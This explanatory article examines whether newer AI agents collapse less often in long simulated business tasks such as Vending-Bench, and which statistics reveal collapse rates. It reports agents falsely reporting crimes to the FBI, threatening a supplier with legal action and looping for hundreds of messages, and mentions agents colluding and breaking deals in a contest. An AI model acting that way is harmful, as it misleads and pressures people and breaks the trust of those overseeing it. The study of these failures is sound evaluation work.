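# Whether newer AI models have fewer catastrophic breakdowns in long agent runs, or only better averages

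## Vending-Bench and how a run collapses

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task by taking actions, reading the result of each before choosing the next. It acts through tools, which are functions for things like sending an email, searching the web or checking a bank balance. Many agents work for minutes or hours at a time. Since early 2025, researchers have also given agents jobs that last for months or a year of simulated time, usually running a small business, to test whether a model that can do every single step can also keep doing them. Newer models earn far more on these tests than older ones did. But a model that runs the business well in one attempt has sometimes, in another, stopped ordering stock, reported imaginary crimes, or repeated one sentence until the test ended. A few excellent runs can raise an average even if the bad runs are no better,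 so higher averages do not show that such breakdowns have become rarer.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) brought the problem to attention. In this test, Andon Labs, a company that builds evaluations for AI agents, put nine language models in charge of a simulated vending machine to measure long-term coherence, the ability to stay on a task through thousands of individually easy steps.

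A run is one complete attempt by an agent at a task. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, calls a run a "trial" and says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. This matters for comparisons across years, because a model that fails in one harness may finish the same task in a better one. The context window is the text that a model can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are chunks of text somewhat shorter than a word. The model has no other record of what has happened, so once the harness drops a message from the window, the agent can recover its content only by looking it up.

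### The simulated business

The agent begins with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine with twelve slots. It finds products and wholesalers with a search engine and orders by email. OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, using web data about the real firms. For physical tasks, the agent gives plain-language instructions to a sub-agent, a second program that can stock the machine, collect the cash, set prices and list the machine's contents. A formula simulates customer purchases. It starts with each product's base sales, reduces them as the price rises above a reference price, adjusts for the weekday, month, weather and variety of products on offer, and adds random noise.

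Time passes only when the agent uses a tool. Each call moves the clock forward five minutes to five hours, and one tool skips to the next morning. If the agent replies without using a tool, the harness sends back a fixed reminder to continue the mission. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.

The harness deliberately shows the model only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, while a typical run uses about 25 million in total. To compensate, the agent has a scratchpad, a store for labelled facts and a searchable database, all with no limit on how much it can write.

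The score is net worth at the end of the run: cash in the bank, cash still in the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. They also had one person play through the same interface for five hours without preparation, finishing with $844. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini beat this on average, with $2,218 and $907 respectively, but each also had a run in which the machine sold nothing.

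### How a run goes wrong

Most of the failures that Backlund and Petersson describe begin with the same small mistake about delivery time. When the agent places an order, it receives a confirmation with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it assumes the goods have arrived and tells the sub-agent to stock the machine. But the goods may not arrive until later in the day, in which case the sub-agent finds an empty storeroom and reports an error. The agent could still recover by waiting for the delivery notice or checking the storeroom again that afternoon, as a person would. Instead, it settles on a wrong explanation for the error and from then on works on a problem that does not exist.

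Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, about 18 simulated days, went through the whole sequence of collapse. The agent mistakenly believed its order had been delivered and could not stock the machine. It also treated ten days without sales as the end of the business, although under the rules only ten days of unpaid fees would end it. By message 190 it was searching the web for emergency contacts at a support organisation that does not exist in the simulation. At message 245 it sent a notice that it was closing the business.

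The simulation offers no way to close the business, so the $2 daily fee continued. The charge suggested that the business was still open, but the agent kept believing it had closed and explained the fee as theft. It complained of unauthorised charges at message 311, and at message 359 it wrote to the FBI to report an automated cybercrime. In a June 2026 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Reality*, Petersson recalled that nobody had programmed the FBI to answer, and that the agent's messages became more extreme as it got no reply. When the harness prompted it to continue, it replied that "the business is dead" and that the matter now belonged to law enforcement. Later replies imitated an entry in a crime database and then a proclamation from the laws of physics. The run lasted 1,076 messages, and the agent never went back to the machine, although by its own count it still had $476 of its $500.

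The worst-scoring o3-mini run began with the same error about goods in transit and a similar search for someone to complain to. Then the agent stopped using the correct format for tool calls. Instead of issuing the command to advance to the next day, it wrote a sentence saying it would do so. The harness sent its standard reminder, and the agent wrote nearly the same sentence again. This continued for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended. The harness was partly responsible, because its reminder did not mention that no valid command had arrived. An ordinary error message might have broken the loop early.

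In a run by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, the agent checked its stock only once, before the products arrived, and wrongly concluded that the supplier had taken the money and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier every day to threaten legal action, shortening the notice it gave from 30 days to one second, while the daily fee used up the agent's funds.

Some derailed runs recover. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245 and then produced nothing useful for hundreds of messages. Eventually it began to write about itself in the third person, as a character in a story. At message 1,081, the character reread an old email and noticed that it had arrived after the attempt to restock. The agent concluded that the goods had been late rather than missing, told the sub-agent to stock the machine, and made some sales.

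In all of these traces the false belief seems to come before the useless actions. Traces that researchers pick for being striking can't establish that order, but Song and Cai (2026) provide some controlled evidence for it in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*. They ran two small models in simulators that recorded the true state of the world at every step, and had the agent write down its own version of that state. Among failed runs near the difficulty level where success dropped sharply, the agent's version went wrong before its first invalid action in 71 to 78 per cent of cases, depending on the task and the model, typically by two steps. The invalid action came first in at most 3 per cent. The design somewhat favours this result, because the agent read its own notes to choose its actions, so bad notes would almost automatically lead to bad actions. Still, the result is consistent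 with the vending machine traces.

### Whether a full memory causes it

Backlund and Petersson checked whether limited memory or growing input could explain the decline they saw. An agent might forget its orders and misremember the rules because it has run out of memory. Language models also tend to do worse as their input gets longer, even when it contains everything they need. For each model, they compared the average day on which the 30,000-token window filled up with the average day on which sales stopped. The input stops growing once the window is full, so if growing input were the cause, the trouble should begin before that day.

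| Model | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Day memory is full | Day sales stop | Difference in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 51 | 102 | +51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 52 | 86 | +34 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 33 | 35 | +2 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 57 | 71 | +14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 9 | 15 | +6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 32 | 8 | −24 |
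| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 47 | 50 | +3 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50 | 65 | +15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 111 | 25 | −86 |

Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after its memory filled. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled and the day sales stopped is 0.167, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Backlund and Petersson conclude from this that growing input length cannot be the only cause of the decline. In their abstract, they go further and suggest that the breakdowns do not stem from memory limits.

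The nine averages weakly support the cautious version and barely support the bold one. With so few data points, the correlation of 0.167 has a 95 per cent interval from about −0.56 to 0.75, so a strong relation in either direction remains possible. Removing one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, raises the correlation to about 0.81. That model's figures may come from a single run, because its average and lowest net worth are identical to the cent, and its average and lowest sales are also identical.

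The figure of 0.81 would not prove the opposite case either. Both dates count simulated days, so a model that uses few messages per day gets a high number in both columns, whatever stops its sales. Averaging also hides differences between runs. Sonnet's 102-day average combines a run that ended after 18 days with others that lasted much longer. A proper test would take both dates from each run and check whether sales were more likely to stop once the context window was full.

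When the context window fills, the input stops growing, but the oldest messages also start to disappear, perhaps including a supplier's address or the record of an order. If forgetting were the cause, we would expect sales to stop some time after the window fills. In three of the nine models, they stopped within a week of that day. The comparison of dates is therefore evidence against input length itself as the explanation, but not against forgetting.

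Backlund and Petersson varied the size of the agent's memory, though only with GPT-4o mini. Agents with a 60,000-token window did worse than agents with 30,000 or 10,000, which fits the idea that long contexts cause failures better than the idea that forgetting does. Each setting had only five runs, and their results varied widely. By June 2026 Backlund had moved towards the length explanation. He told Latent Space that the main lesson of the first Vending-Bench was, roughly, that very full context windows "crashed the models", at a time when AI developers did not yet train for long contexts. This is nearly the opposite of the claim in the paper's abstract, and he did not cite new data for it.

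One of the podcast's hosts suggested repetition as another possible cause, since an agent that tries to quit and sees the same charge thirty times has a context window full of its own failed attempts. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had already found a similar effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, and asked them turn after turn to add the numbers for certain words to a running total. Then they rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. With a clean history, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the worse the same models did on the next sum, even though the history was no longer. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Using a larger model did not eliminate it, but training a model to reason at length before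 answering did. The accuracy of these "thinking" models at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Self-conditioning fits the FBI run well, because once the agent had announced the closure, most of what it could read was its own correspondence about it. It fits the o3-mini run less well, because o3-mini reasons before it answers and still failed to issue a valid command for the rest of the run. Reasoning may not prevent self-conditioning as fully when a model runs a business as when it adds up numbers, which is a much narrower task.

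Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried the opposite intervention by removing history. On tasks such as keeping track of several account balances, agents that saw only recent messages and a carried-over state lost accuracy faster as the number of steps grew than agents that saw everything. Agents also seldom recovered after a first error. Most of the nine models tested were small or already old by 2026, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. Still, a shorter context did harm here, whereas it seemed to help in the GPT-4o mini experiment.

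The cause of the 2025 collapses is still unclear. Length, forgetting and self-conditioning may all have contributed, quite possibly in the same run. Developers can address length by training models on longer inputs, and self-conditioning by training them to reason before acting. Harness builders can address forgetting by providing better ways to keep notes. All three kinds of work have continued since then, so it is plausible that collapses have become rarer, but any improvement may not be due to the models alone.

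### What counts as a collapse

A collapse is a run that ends in insolvency, or in which the agent stops operating the business and does not recover. Insolvency means the business runs out of money under the simulator's rules, whatever the cause. A coherence failure is a collapse caused by a false belief or repetitive loop that the agent does not correct.

Coherence failure and insolvency can occur together, as they did in the Haiku run, where a false belief about a supplier led to months of threats while the daily fee used up the cash. But the FBI run lost coherence with 95 per cent of its money still in the bank. An idle agent in Vending-Bench can hardly become insolvent, because $500 covers the $2 daily fee for 250 days, and even o3-mini, which got furthest through the calendar, reached only day 222. If an agent stops using tools, simulated time also stops and it pays no more fees. Conversely,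 an agent can go bankrupt while following an intelligible plan. In the online-shop simulator from *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), two runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were bankrupt by day 17, before any sales revenue had reached the account.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) defines a "meltdown" as the shift from coherent but wrong behaviour to looping, self-contradiction and invented tool results. Coherence failure is a broader term that includes meltdowns. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's second-shortest run, the agent blamed poor sales on the machine's location, when in fact it had not understood how to stock the machine. It then looked into permits and set up meetings about other sites. These steps would have been sensible if the location had been the problem, so the run may never have contained a meltdown, even though the business suffered.

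A poor year differs from a collapse, because an agent can make many management errors and still be running the business on the last day. GPT-4o mini sold more items on average than the human player, 473 against 344, but earned less because it set its prices too low. Even in its most profitable run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept ordering new products when it could have restocked from its own storeroom.

Whether a run counts as a collapse can depend on its length, because recovery takes time. The Gemini 2.0 Flash agent reread the decisive email only at message 1,081, so its run would have counted as a collapse if the cap had been 1,000 messages. A collapse rate, meaning the share of runs that collapse, therefore applies only to a particular model, task and run length.

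The lowest score does not identify the worst breakdown either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lowest net worth was $476, the same sum that the agent in the FBI run reported. That is tied with Gemini 1.5 Flash for the highest minimum among the nine models. An agent that gives up in the first weeks keeps its money, while one that carries on and trades badly can lose most of it. Ranking the models by their lowest net worth would therefore put one of the strangest failures near the top. Backlund and Petersson write that all models had runs in which they went bankrupt, but no model's lowest net worth fell below $157. Although that figure includes unsold stock, "bankrupt" seems to cover runs that had failed in other ways.

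### Two explanations for better averages

Andon Labs has since replaced the original test with a harder one. The new version runs for a full simulated year, and its headline score is the average of five runs per model, according to *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary by the research group Epoch AI. Scores have risen with each generation of models. In a 2026 contest version, where several agents compete on the same street, Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The rules differ too much to compare this result directly with Sonnet's $2,218, but there is little doubt that typical runs have improved.

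One explanation is that newer models collapse less often. Backlund told Latent Space that the early models "crashed out earlier" and that current ones survive the full year "all the time", but he gave no count of runs. He also said that Andon Labs had improved the harness, the software around the model, for the second version, so any gain in survival may come partly from that change.

The other explanation is that newer models earn more only in the runs that go well, and collapse about as often as before. An average can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations, because it combines how often runs collapse with how much the other runs earn. In the February 2025 data, o3-mini increased its net worth in four of its five runs and Sonnet in only three, yet Sonnet's average was more than twice as high. Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged $572, a profit on the starting $500, although four of its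 five runs failed within a few days without making a sale.

If newer models collapse less often, the share of collapsed runs should fall from one model to its successor when both work in the same harness for the same length of time. If only the good runs have improved, that share should stay roughly the same while the gap between a model's best and worst runs widens. The result could also be mixed, with the crude breakdowns of 2025 replaced by others that are harder to spot in a final balance.

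## Average score, collapse rate and unsupervised use

The average score of a set of runs depends on how often they collapse, how well the other runs do, and how much money is left after a collapse. Let p be the collapse rate, G the average result of a good run (one that does not collapse) and B the average result of a collapsed run. Then:

mean = (1 − p)G + pB

Suppose a model collapses in 20 per cent of its runs, with good runs ending at $2,500 and collapsed runs at $300. Its average is 0.8 × $2,500 + 0.2 × $300 = $2,060. If its successor collapses just as often but ends good runs at $10,000, the average rises by $6,000 to $8,060. If the successor instead collapses in only 2 per cent of runs, with good and collapsed runs ending at the same amounts as before, the average rises by $396 to $2,456.

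Preventing collapses cannot raise the average above G. The original model would average only $440 more if it never collapsed. A large rise in G, however, can raise the average even if most runs collapse. A model whose good runs end at $10,000 would have to collapse in about 82 per cent of its runs before its average fell back to $2,060.

Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had one good run in five on Vending-Bench, shows the effect on a small scale. The other four runs had no sales, so they cannot have ended above the starting $500. Together with the model's average and minimum, this implies that the good run ended between $883 and $955, more than the human player finished with.

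### What other statistics show

Researchers often report a second number beside the average. The table compares several such numbers for the three imaginary models, assuming for simplicity that every good run ends at exactly G and every collapsed run at exactly B.

| | Original model | High earner | Steady model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse rate | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| Result of a good run | $2,500 | $10,000 | $2,500 |
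| Mean | $2,060 | $8,060 | $2,456 |
| Standard deviation | $880 | $3,880 | $308 |
| Geometric mean | $1,636 | $4,959 | $2,396 |
| Collapsed run divided by mean | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Average of the worst 5% of runs | $300 | $300 | $1,620 |

The standard deviation measures how far results typically lie from the mean. Here it equals (G − B) × √(p(1 − p)), so it grows when good runs get better, even if the collapse rate stays the same. For given values of G and B, it is also the same at collapse rates of 20 and 80 per cent, because p(1 − p) is 0.16 in both cases.

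Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, avoid the standard deviation for a related reason. Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it for good results, and scores during training often form two clusters, one near the starting level and one near the best level the program reaches. They prefer to measure spread with the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. But that range is zero for all three models in the table, because it leaves out the bottom quarter of runs, where the collapses are. Chan and colleagues recognise that it excludes the scores at both extremes, and they add a separate measure of risk. When they tested common algorithms, those with the best median score were not always the most reliable.

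Dividing the worst run by the mean can be a misleading measure of reliability, because the ratio also depends heavily on G. It drops from 0.15 for the original model to 0.04 for the high earner, although both collapse equally often. In the real Vending-Bench results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a ratio of 0.21 and Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.83, but Flash looks much more reliable only because most of its runs were about equally bad. The ratio also depends on luck. In five runs, the steady model has a 90 per cent chance of showing no collapse, which would give it a ratio of 1.

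The geometric mean of n results is the nth root of their product. It suits cases where each result multiplies the last, as when an agent reinvests everything it has. *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) reviews a coin flip, devised by Ole Peters and Murray Gell-Mann, that shows why. Heads increases the player's money by 50 per cent and tails reduces it by 40 per cent, so the average gain from one flip is 5 per cent. But a player who keeps betting everything will typically see about as many tails as heads, and one of each multiplies the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 flips, the typical player has about 0.5 per cent of the starting sum left, but a few enormous winners raise the average over all possible players to more than 130 times the starting sum.

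Economists dispute the far larger conclusions Peters has drawn from such examples. According to the Tinbergen Institute's *Views of fellows Peter Wakker and Tong Wang on the ergodicity problem* (2020), Wakker, Wang and Jason Doctor reject his claim to have a replacement for existing economic theory. That dispute doesn't affect the arithmetic of the coin flip.

The geometric mean has two drawbacks for comparing agents. It still rewards a higher G, and it ranks the high earner far above the steady model. It is also very sensitive to how much money is left after a collapse. If collapsed runs of the original model ended at $3 instead of $300, its geometric mean would fall from $1,636 to $651, and a single run ending at zero would make it zero. Vending-Bench also gives every run a fresh $500, so losses don't carry over between runs.

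Expected shortfall, the average of the worst outcomes, is the only measure in the table that is the same for the original model and the high earner. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, proposed it as a replacement for value at risk, then the standard measure in banking. At the 5 per cent level, value at risk is the smallest loss among the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, so two investments can have the same value at risk even if one can lose far more. Expected shortfall is the average of all the outcomes in that worst 5 per cent. The Basel Committee (2016), which sets international standards for bank regulation, switched to expected shortfall to capture rare, severe losses better.

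AI researchers have since adopted the measure. Chan and colleagues apply it to repeated runs of a trained agent, and *SHARP* (2026) compares the safety of language models mainly by their average risk score on the worst 5 per cent of prompts.

Expected shortfall is easy to miscalculate when many runs have the same result. The steady model's worst 5 per cent of runs average $1,620, because they include the 2 per cent of all runs that collapsed and another 3 per cent that were ordinary good runs. The common shortcut of averaging every result at or below the 5 per cent threshold fails here because the threshold is $2,500, so it includes every run and gives the overall mean of $2,456. Acerbi and Tasche warn about this problem, which does not arise when scores vary continuously.

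Expected shortfall can't replace the collapse rate, even if it is calculated correctly. Over the worst 5 per cent of runs, it is $300 for any model that collapses in at least 5 per cent of them, whether the rate is 6 or 60 per cent. The two figures work best together, since the collapse rate measures how often runs collapse and expected shortfall measures how bad the worst runs are. Five runs are far too few to estimate either well.

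### Collapse over time

A 20 per cent collapse rate means little without the length of the run. The hazard rate is the chance that a run still going collapses in the next unit of time. If it is constant, a 20 per cent chance of collapse over a year corresponds to about 0.06 per cent per day. The same agent would collapse in only about 2 per cent of month-long runs, so a one-month trial would usually show no collapse. It would collapse in about 36 per cent of two-year runs and 67 per cent of five-year runs.

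Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that AI agents fail at a roughly constant rate. He used data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete by how long a skilled person would need for them. He proposed that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and that an agent that fails any of them fails the whole task. The chance of success then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing two days' work.

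High reliability is therefore possible only on tasks much shorter than the agent's half-life. The longest task on which an agent succeeds with probability q is ln(q)/ln(0.5) times its half-life. This is about a third of the half-life for 80 per cent success, a seventh for 90 per cent and a seventieth for 99 per cent. An agent with a 20 per cent yearly collapse rate has a half-life of about three years, but its risk of collapse passes 1 per cent after 16 days.

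The same mathematics makes small improvements valuable, because halving the hazard doubles how long an agent can run at any given level of reliability. Sinha and colleagues make this point about single steps. If one error ruins a task, an agent that gets 99 per cent of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps. Raising its accuracy to 99.9 per cent increases that to 693.

METR's data gave the constant-hazard model some support, because its curve matched the success rates about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord judged the match from the plots and called for a formal comparison. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the task length for 80 per cent success was four to six times shorter than for 50 per cent, whereas a constant hazard predicts about three times.

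In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter, k, for how the hazard changes during a task. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Every AI model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6. With a k of 0.6, an agent would complete 35 per cent of tasks twice as long as its half-life, rather than 25 per cent. But the longest task it could do with 99 per cent reliability would shrink from a seventieth of the half-life to less than a thousandth. Ord cautioned that METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and puts the longest task at 99 per cent reliability twenty times higher, so it is unclear how long a task agents can do at that level of reliability.

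A falling curve across many tasks does not show that the risk falls within any one of them. Suppose half of all vending machines are in easy locations, where the agent never collapses, and half are in hard ones, where it has a 40 per cent chance of collapsing each year. In the first year 20 per cent of the agents collapse, in the second 15 per cent of the survivors, and in the third about 11 per cent. The overall rate falls because agents in hard locations drop out first, even though no agent has become safer. Ord himself raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

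Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that under a standard model of how tasks differ in difficulty, no curve of the kinds fitted to METR's data can rule out a hazard that rises within each task, however precisely researchers measure the curve. Repeated runs of the same task can help show how the hazard changes. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task. The two-hour task is harder if the hazard rises with time, because its second hour carries a higher risk of failure than its first, and easier if the hazard falls.

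Zhao applied this test to METR's repeated runs and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's earlier data release, the runs suggested a rising hazard. In the newer release, the main analysis suggested the same for nine of the ten strongest models, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The test also assumes that a long task behaves like a short one continued. If long tasks are harder for agents in ways that human working time doesn't reflect, the results would look the same even if the hazard weren't rising. For now, there is little reason to believe that an agent becomes safer the longer it works, and some reason to suspect that it becomes less safe.

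Unlike METR's tasks, running a business allows an agent to recover from mistakes such as setting a bad price or ordering the wrong drinks. The chance of an error on a given day is therefore much higher than the chance of collapse. The Vending-Bench runs suggest that the risk of collapse may vary over time. Many runs went wrong around an early delivery, which points to a high risk in the first weeks. But Backlund and Petersson describe long periods in which o3-mini hardly used its tools, with its net worth dropping at about day 150.

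How to manage an agent depends on how its risk of breakdown changes over time. If the risk is concentrated at the start, an owner could watch the agent closely for a month and then leave it alone. If the risk is constant, a month without trouble doesn't make trouble less likely in the next month. If the risk rises, regularly restarting the agent with a clean history and a summary of the accounts might be safer.

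### Why the collapse rate matters without supervision

Unsupervised deployment means that no person checks the agent's actions before they take effect. One reason to judge such agents by their collapse rate is the size of the possible losses. A Vending-Bench agent can lose only about its starting $500, but an agent with a credit line or authority to sign contracts can lose far more than its owner gave it. B is then a large negative number. Once a collapse costs more than about $31,000, the steadier of the two imaginary models has the higher average as well as the lower collapse rate. An average that included such losses would be a fair guide, but simulators that cap the loss leave them out, and a handful of real runs would probably miss them.

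A collapse can also end the business, and with it all later profits. If each collapse is final, the high earner completes an average of four good years before it fails, and the steady model completes 49. At yearly profits of $9,500 and $2,000, the high earner makes $38,000 on average and the steady model makes $98,000. However, the steady model needs about 25 runs to catch up, which weakens the argument for it when each run lasts a year. If each run lasts a day, it catches up within a month.

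Without supervision, an error can also continue for as long as the agent keeps running. The o3-mini agent that forgot how to issue commands repeated itself for about 1,300 messages, though anyone reading the log would have noticed within minutes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a run, taken from another collection, in which an agent needed information from a colleague on an office chat system. The agent renamed its own account after the colleague, sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer.

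In the 95 failed runs, the original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 72 per cent of them, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool detected a problem in 31 per cent of the runs, but no response removed the error. Wang and colleagues had a language model classify the runs, so the percentages are uncertain. Because they studied only failures, the figures also don't show how often agents catch their mistakes in time. Still, a person checking these runs would often have had the evidence and the time to step in.

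The risk also grows with the number of agents. If a company runs 100 agents, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of collapsing in a year, the chance that at least one collapses is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent. On average two will collapse each year, and the company can plan for that. But copies of the same model may not fail independently, because they tend to respond to inputs in the same way. A change in how suppliers word their emails could mislead all of them in the same week. If they always failed together, the average would still be two collapses a year, but all 100 agents would fail about once every 50 years on average, with no collapses in other years.

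Acerbi and Tasche make the same point about investments, where spreading money around reduces risk unless the losses can happen together. Agents may also share a weakness outside the model. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs by one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written.

### When the average is enough

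None of these arguments applies to every deployment. Suppose a company owns 100 vending machines, puts $500 in each, and uses agents that fail independently and cannot borrow. By the end of the year it would expect a total of $806,000 with the high earner, with a standard deviation of about $39,000, and about $246,000 with the steady model. Even a very bad year with the high earner would be far better than a good year with the steady model, so the company should choose the higher average and accept that about 20 machines will fail. If all the agents failed together one year in five, it could still prefer the high earner, provided it could survive such a year.

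Monitoring can make the collapse rate matter even less. Someone who checks the sales figures once a week, without approving individual actions, could notice that a machine has stopped selling and restart its agent. If this raised the final balance of the high earner's collapsed runs from $300 to $9,000, its average would rise from $8,060 to $9,800, so the check would be worth up to $1,740 per run. Even perfect monitoring would add at most $44 per run for the steady model.

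This works only if the damage is reversible. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the error came from a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Restoring an agent also doesn't undo what it has done in the outside world, and an agent that no longer has a record of a payment may make it again.

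Each rescue may also become harder as agents improve. METR (2026) expects that an agent needing half as many interventions would probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention would take more human work. It also notes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98 per cent or more, because mistakes have serious consequences and the results are hard to check. The high earner's 20 per cent collapse rate would make it unsuitable for such tasks, whatever its average score.

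## What a few runs can show about a rare collapse

A model that collapses in 20 per cent of its runs will get through five runs without a collapse about a third of the time, since 0.8^5 is 0.33. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times, and Fan and colleagues used five runs again in 2026. A model that collapses in only 1 per cent of its runs has a 95 per cent chance of getting through five without a collapse. That result is therefore only about three times as likely with the safer model.

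### How much a clean record rules out

Suppose that runs are independent and that each collapses with probability p. The chance that all n runs are clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the highest collapse rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is a 95 per cent upper limit, meaning that if the true rate were above it, n clean runs would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. The rule of three approximates the limit as 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

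| Clean runs | Upper limit on collapse rate | Rule of three | Chance of this record at a true rate of 20% | Chance at a true rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 33% | 77% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 11% | 60% |
| 24 | 12% | 12.5% | 0.5% | 29% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 0.1% | 21% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% | below 0.1% | 5% |
| 299 | 1% | 1% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

It takes 299 clean runs to show that the rate is below 1 per cent. In *ANI-Gamut*, Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure how often agents that configure computer networks damage services that other customers already use. They calculated that showing a rate below 1 per cent would take a few hundred runs per condition. Their pilot had between 4 and 20 runs per condition and produced no damage, but even 20 clean runs are consistent with a rate as high as 14 per cent.

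A report of zero failures should therefore give the number of runs and the upper limit on the failure rate. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on methods for evaluating AI systems, reports 0 events in 20 cases as an upper limit of 13.9 per cent and compares that with a tolerance of 20 per cent set beforehand. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that some AI developers' reports gave a rate of zero without a clear number of trials, so readers can't calculate a limit.

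### Comparing two models

In Fan and colleagues' online-shop simulator, GPT-5.5 went bankrupt in two of five runs, and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went bankrupt in none of its five. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split this uneven if the two models were equally prone to bankruptcy. In that case, the two bankruptcies would be equally likely to fall on any of the 45 possible pairs of runs. Both belong to GPT-5.5 in 10 of these pairs and to GPT-5.6 Sol in another 10, so the probability is 20/45, or 0.44.

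If each model is run five times and the newer one never collapses, the older one must collapse at least four times for the difference to pass the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Three collapses would give a p-value of 0.17. If an older model collapsed in 40 per cent of runs and its successor never did, an experiment of this size would detect the improvement only 9 per cent of the time.

For larger samples, a standard formula gives the number of runs per model needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at that threshold:

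n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a 10 per cent collapse rate from a 5 per cent one takes about 430 runs of each model, or about 470 with Fisher's test, which is more cautious. Distinguishing 20 per cent from 2 per cent takes about 45 runs of each, or somewhat over 50 with Fisher's test. A well-funded experiment can therefore detect a very large improvement, but not a halving of the rate.

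Improvements in an average score can be much easier to detect. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that 9 runs per agent are enough to detect a gain of 2 percentage points on a coding benchmark, and that 36 are enough to detect a gain of 1 point. But each of those runs covers 500 separate tasks. A year of running a shop takes longer and gives only one yes-or-no result for estimating the collapse rate.

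### Worst scores and error bars

Researchers sometimes report the worst of n, the lowest score among n runs. It tends to fall as n grows, because each extra run is another chance to collapse. If a model collapses in 10 per cent of runs, it has a 27 per cent chance of collapsing at least once in three runs, 41 per cent in five, 65 per cent in ten and 96 per cent in thirty. *MerchantBench* (2026), another online-shop simulator, uses three runs for each combination of model and harness, so its worst scores would look better than those from five runs even if the models were equally reliable.

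If one model has ten runs and another has five, a fair comparison of worst scores takes the first model's average worst score over all possible sets of five runs and compares it with the second model's worst score. If one of the ten runs collapsed, half of those sets include it. The collapse rate doesn't need this correction and can use all the runs.

Ordinary error bars are misleading for a different reason, which is that the usual formula breaks down when there are only a few runs. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends calculating the standard error of a success rate as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of runs, and extending the error bar 1.96 standard errors in each direction. This works well for the tests Miller mainly discusses, which have hundreds or thousands of questions. But with no collapses in five runs, the formula gives a standard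 error of zero, as if the model could never collapse. With one collapse in five, it gives a range of −15 to 55 per cent for the collapse rate.

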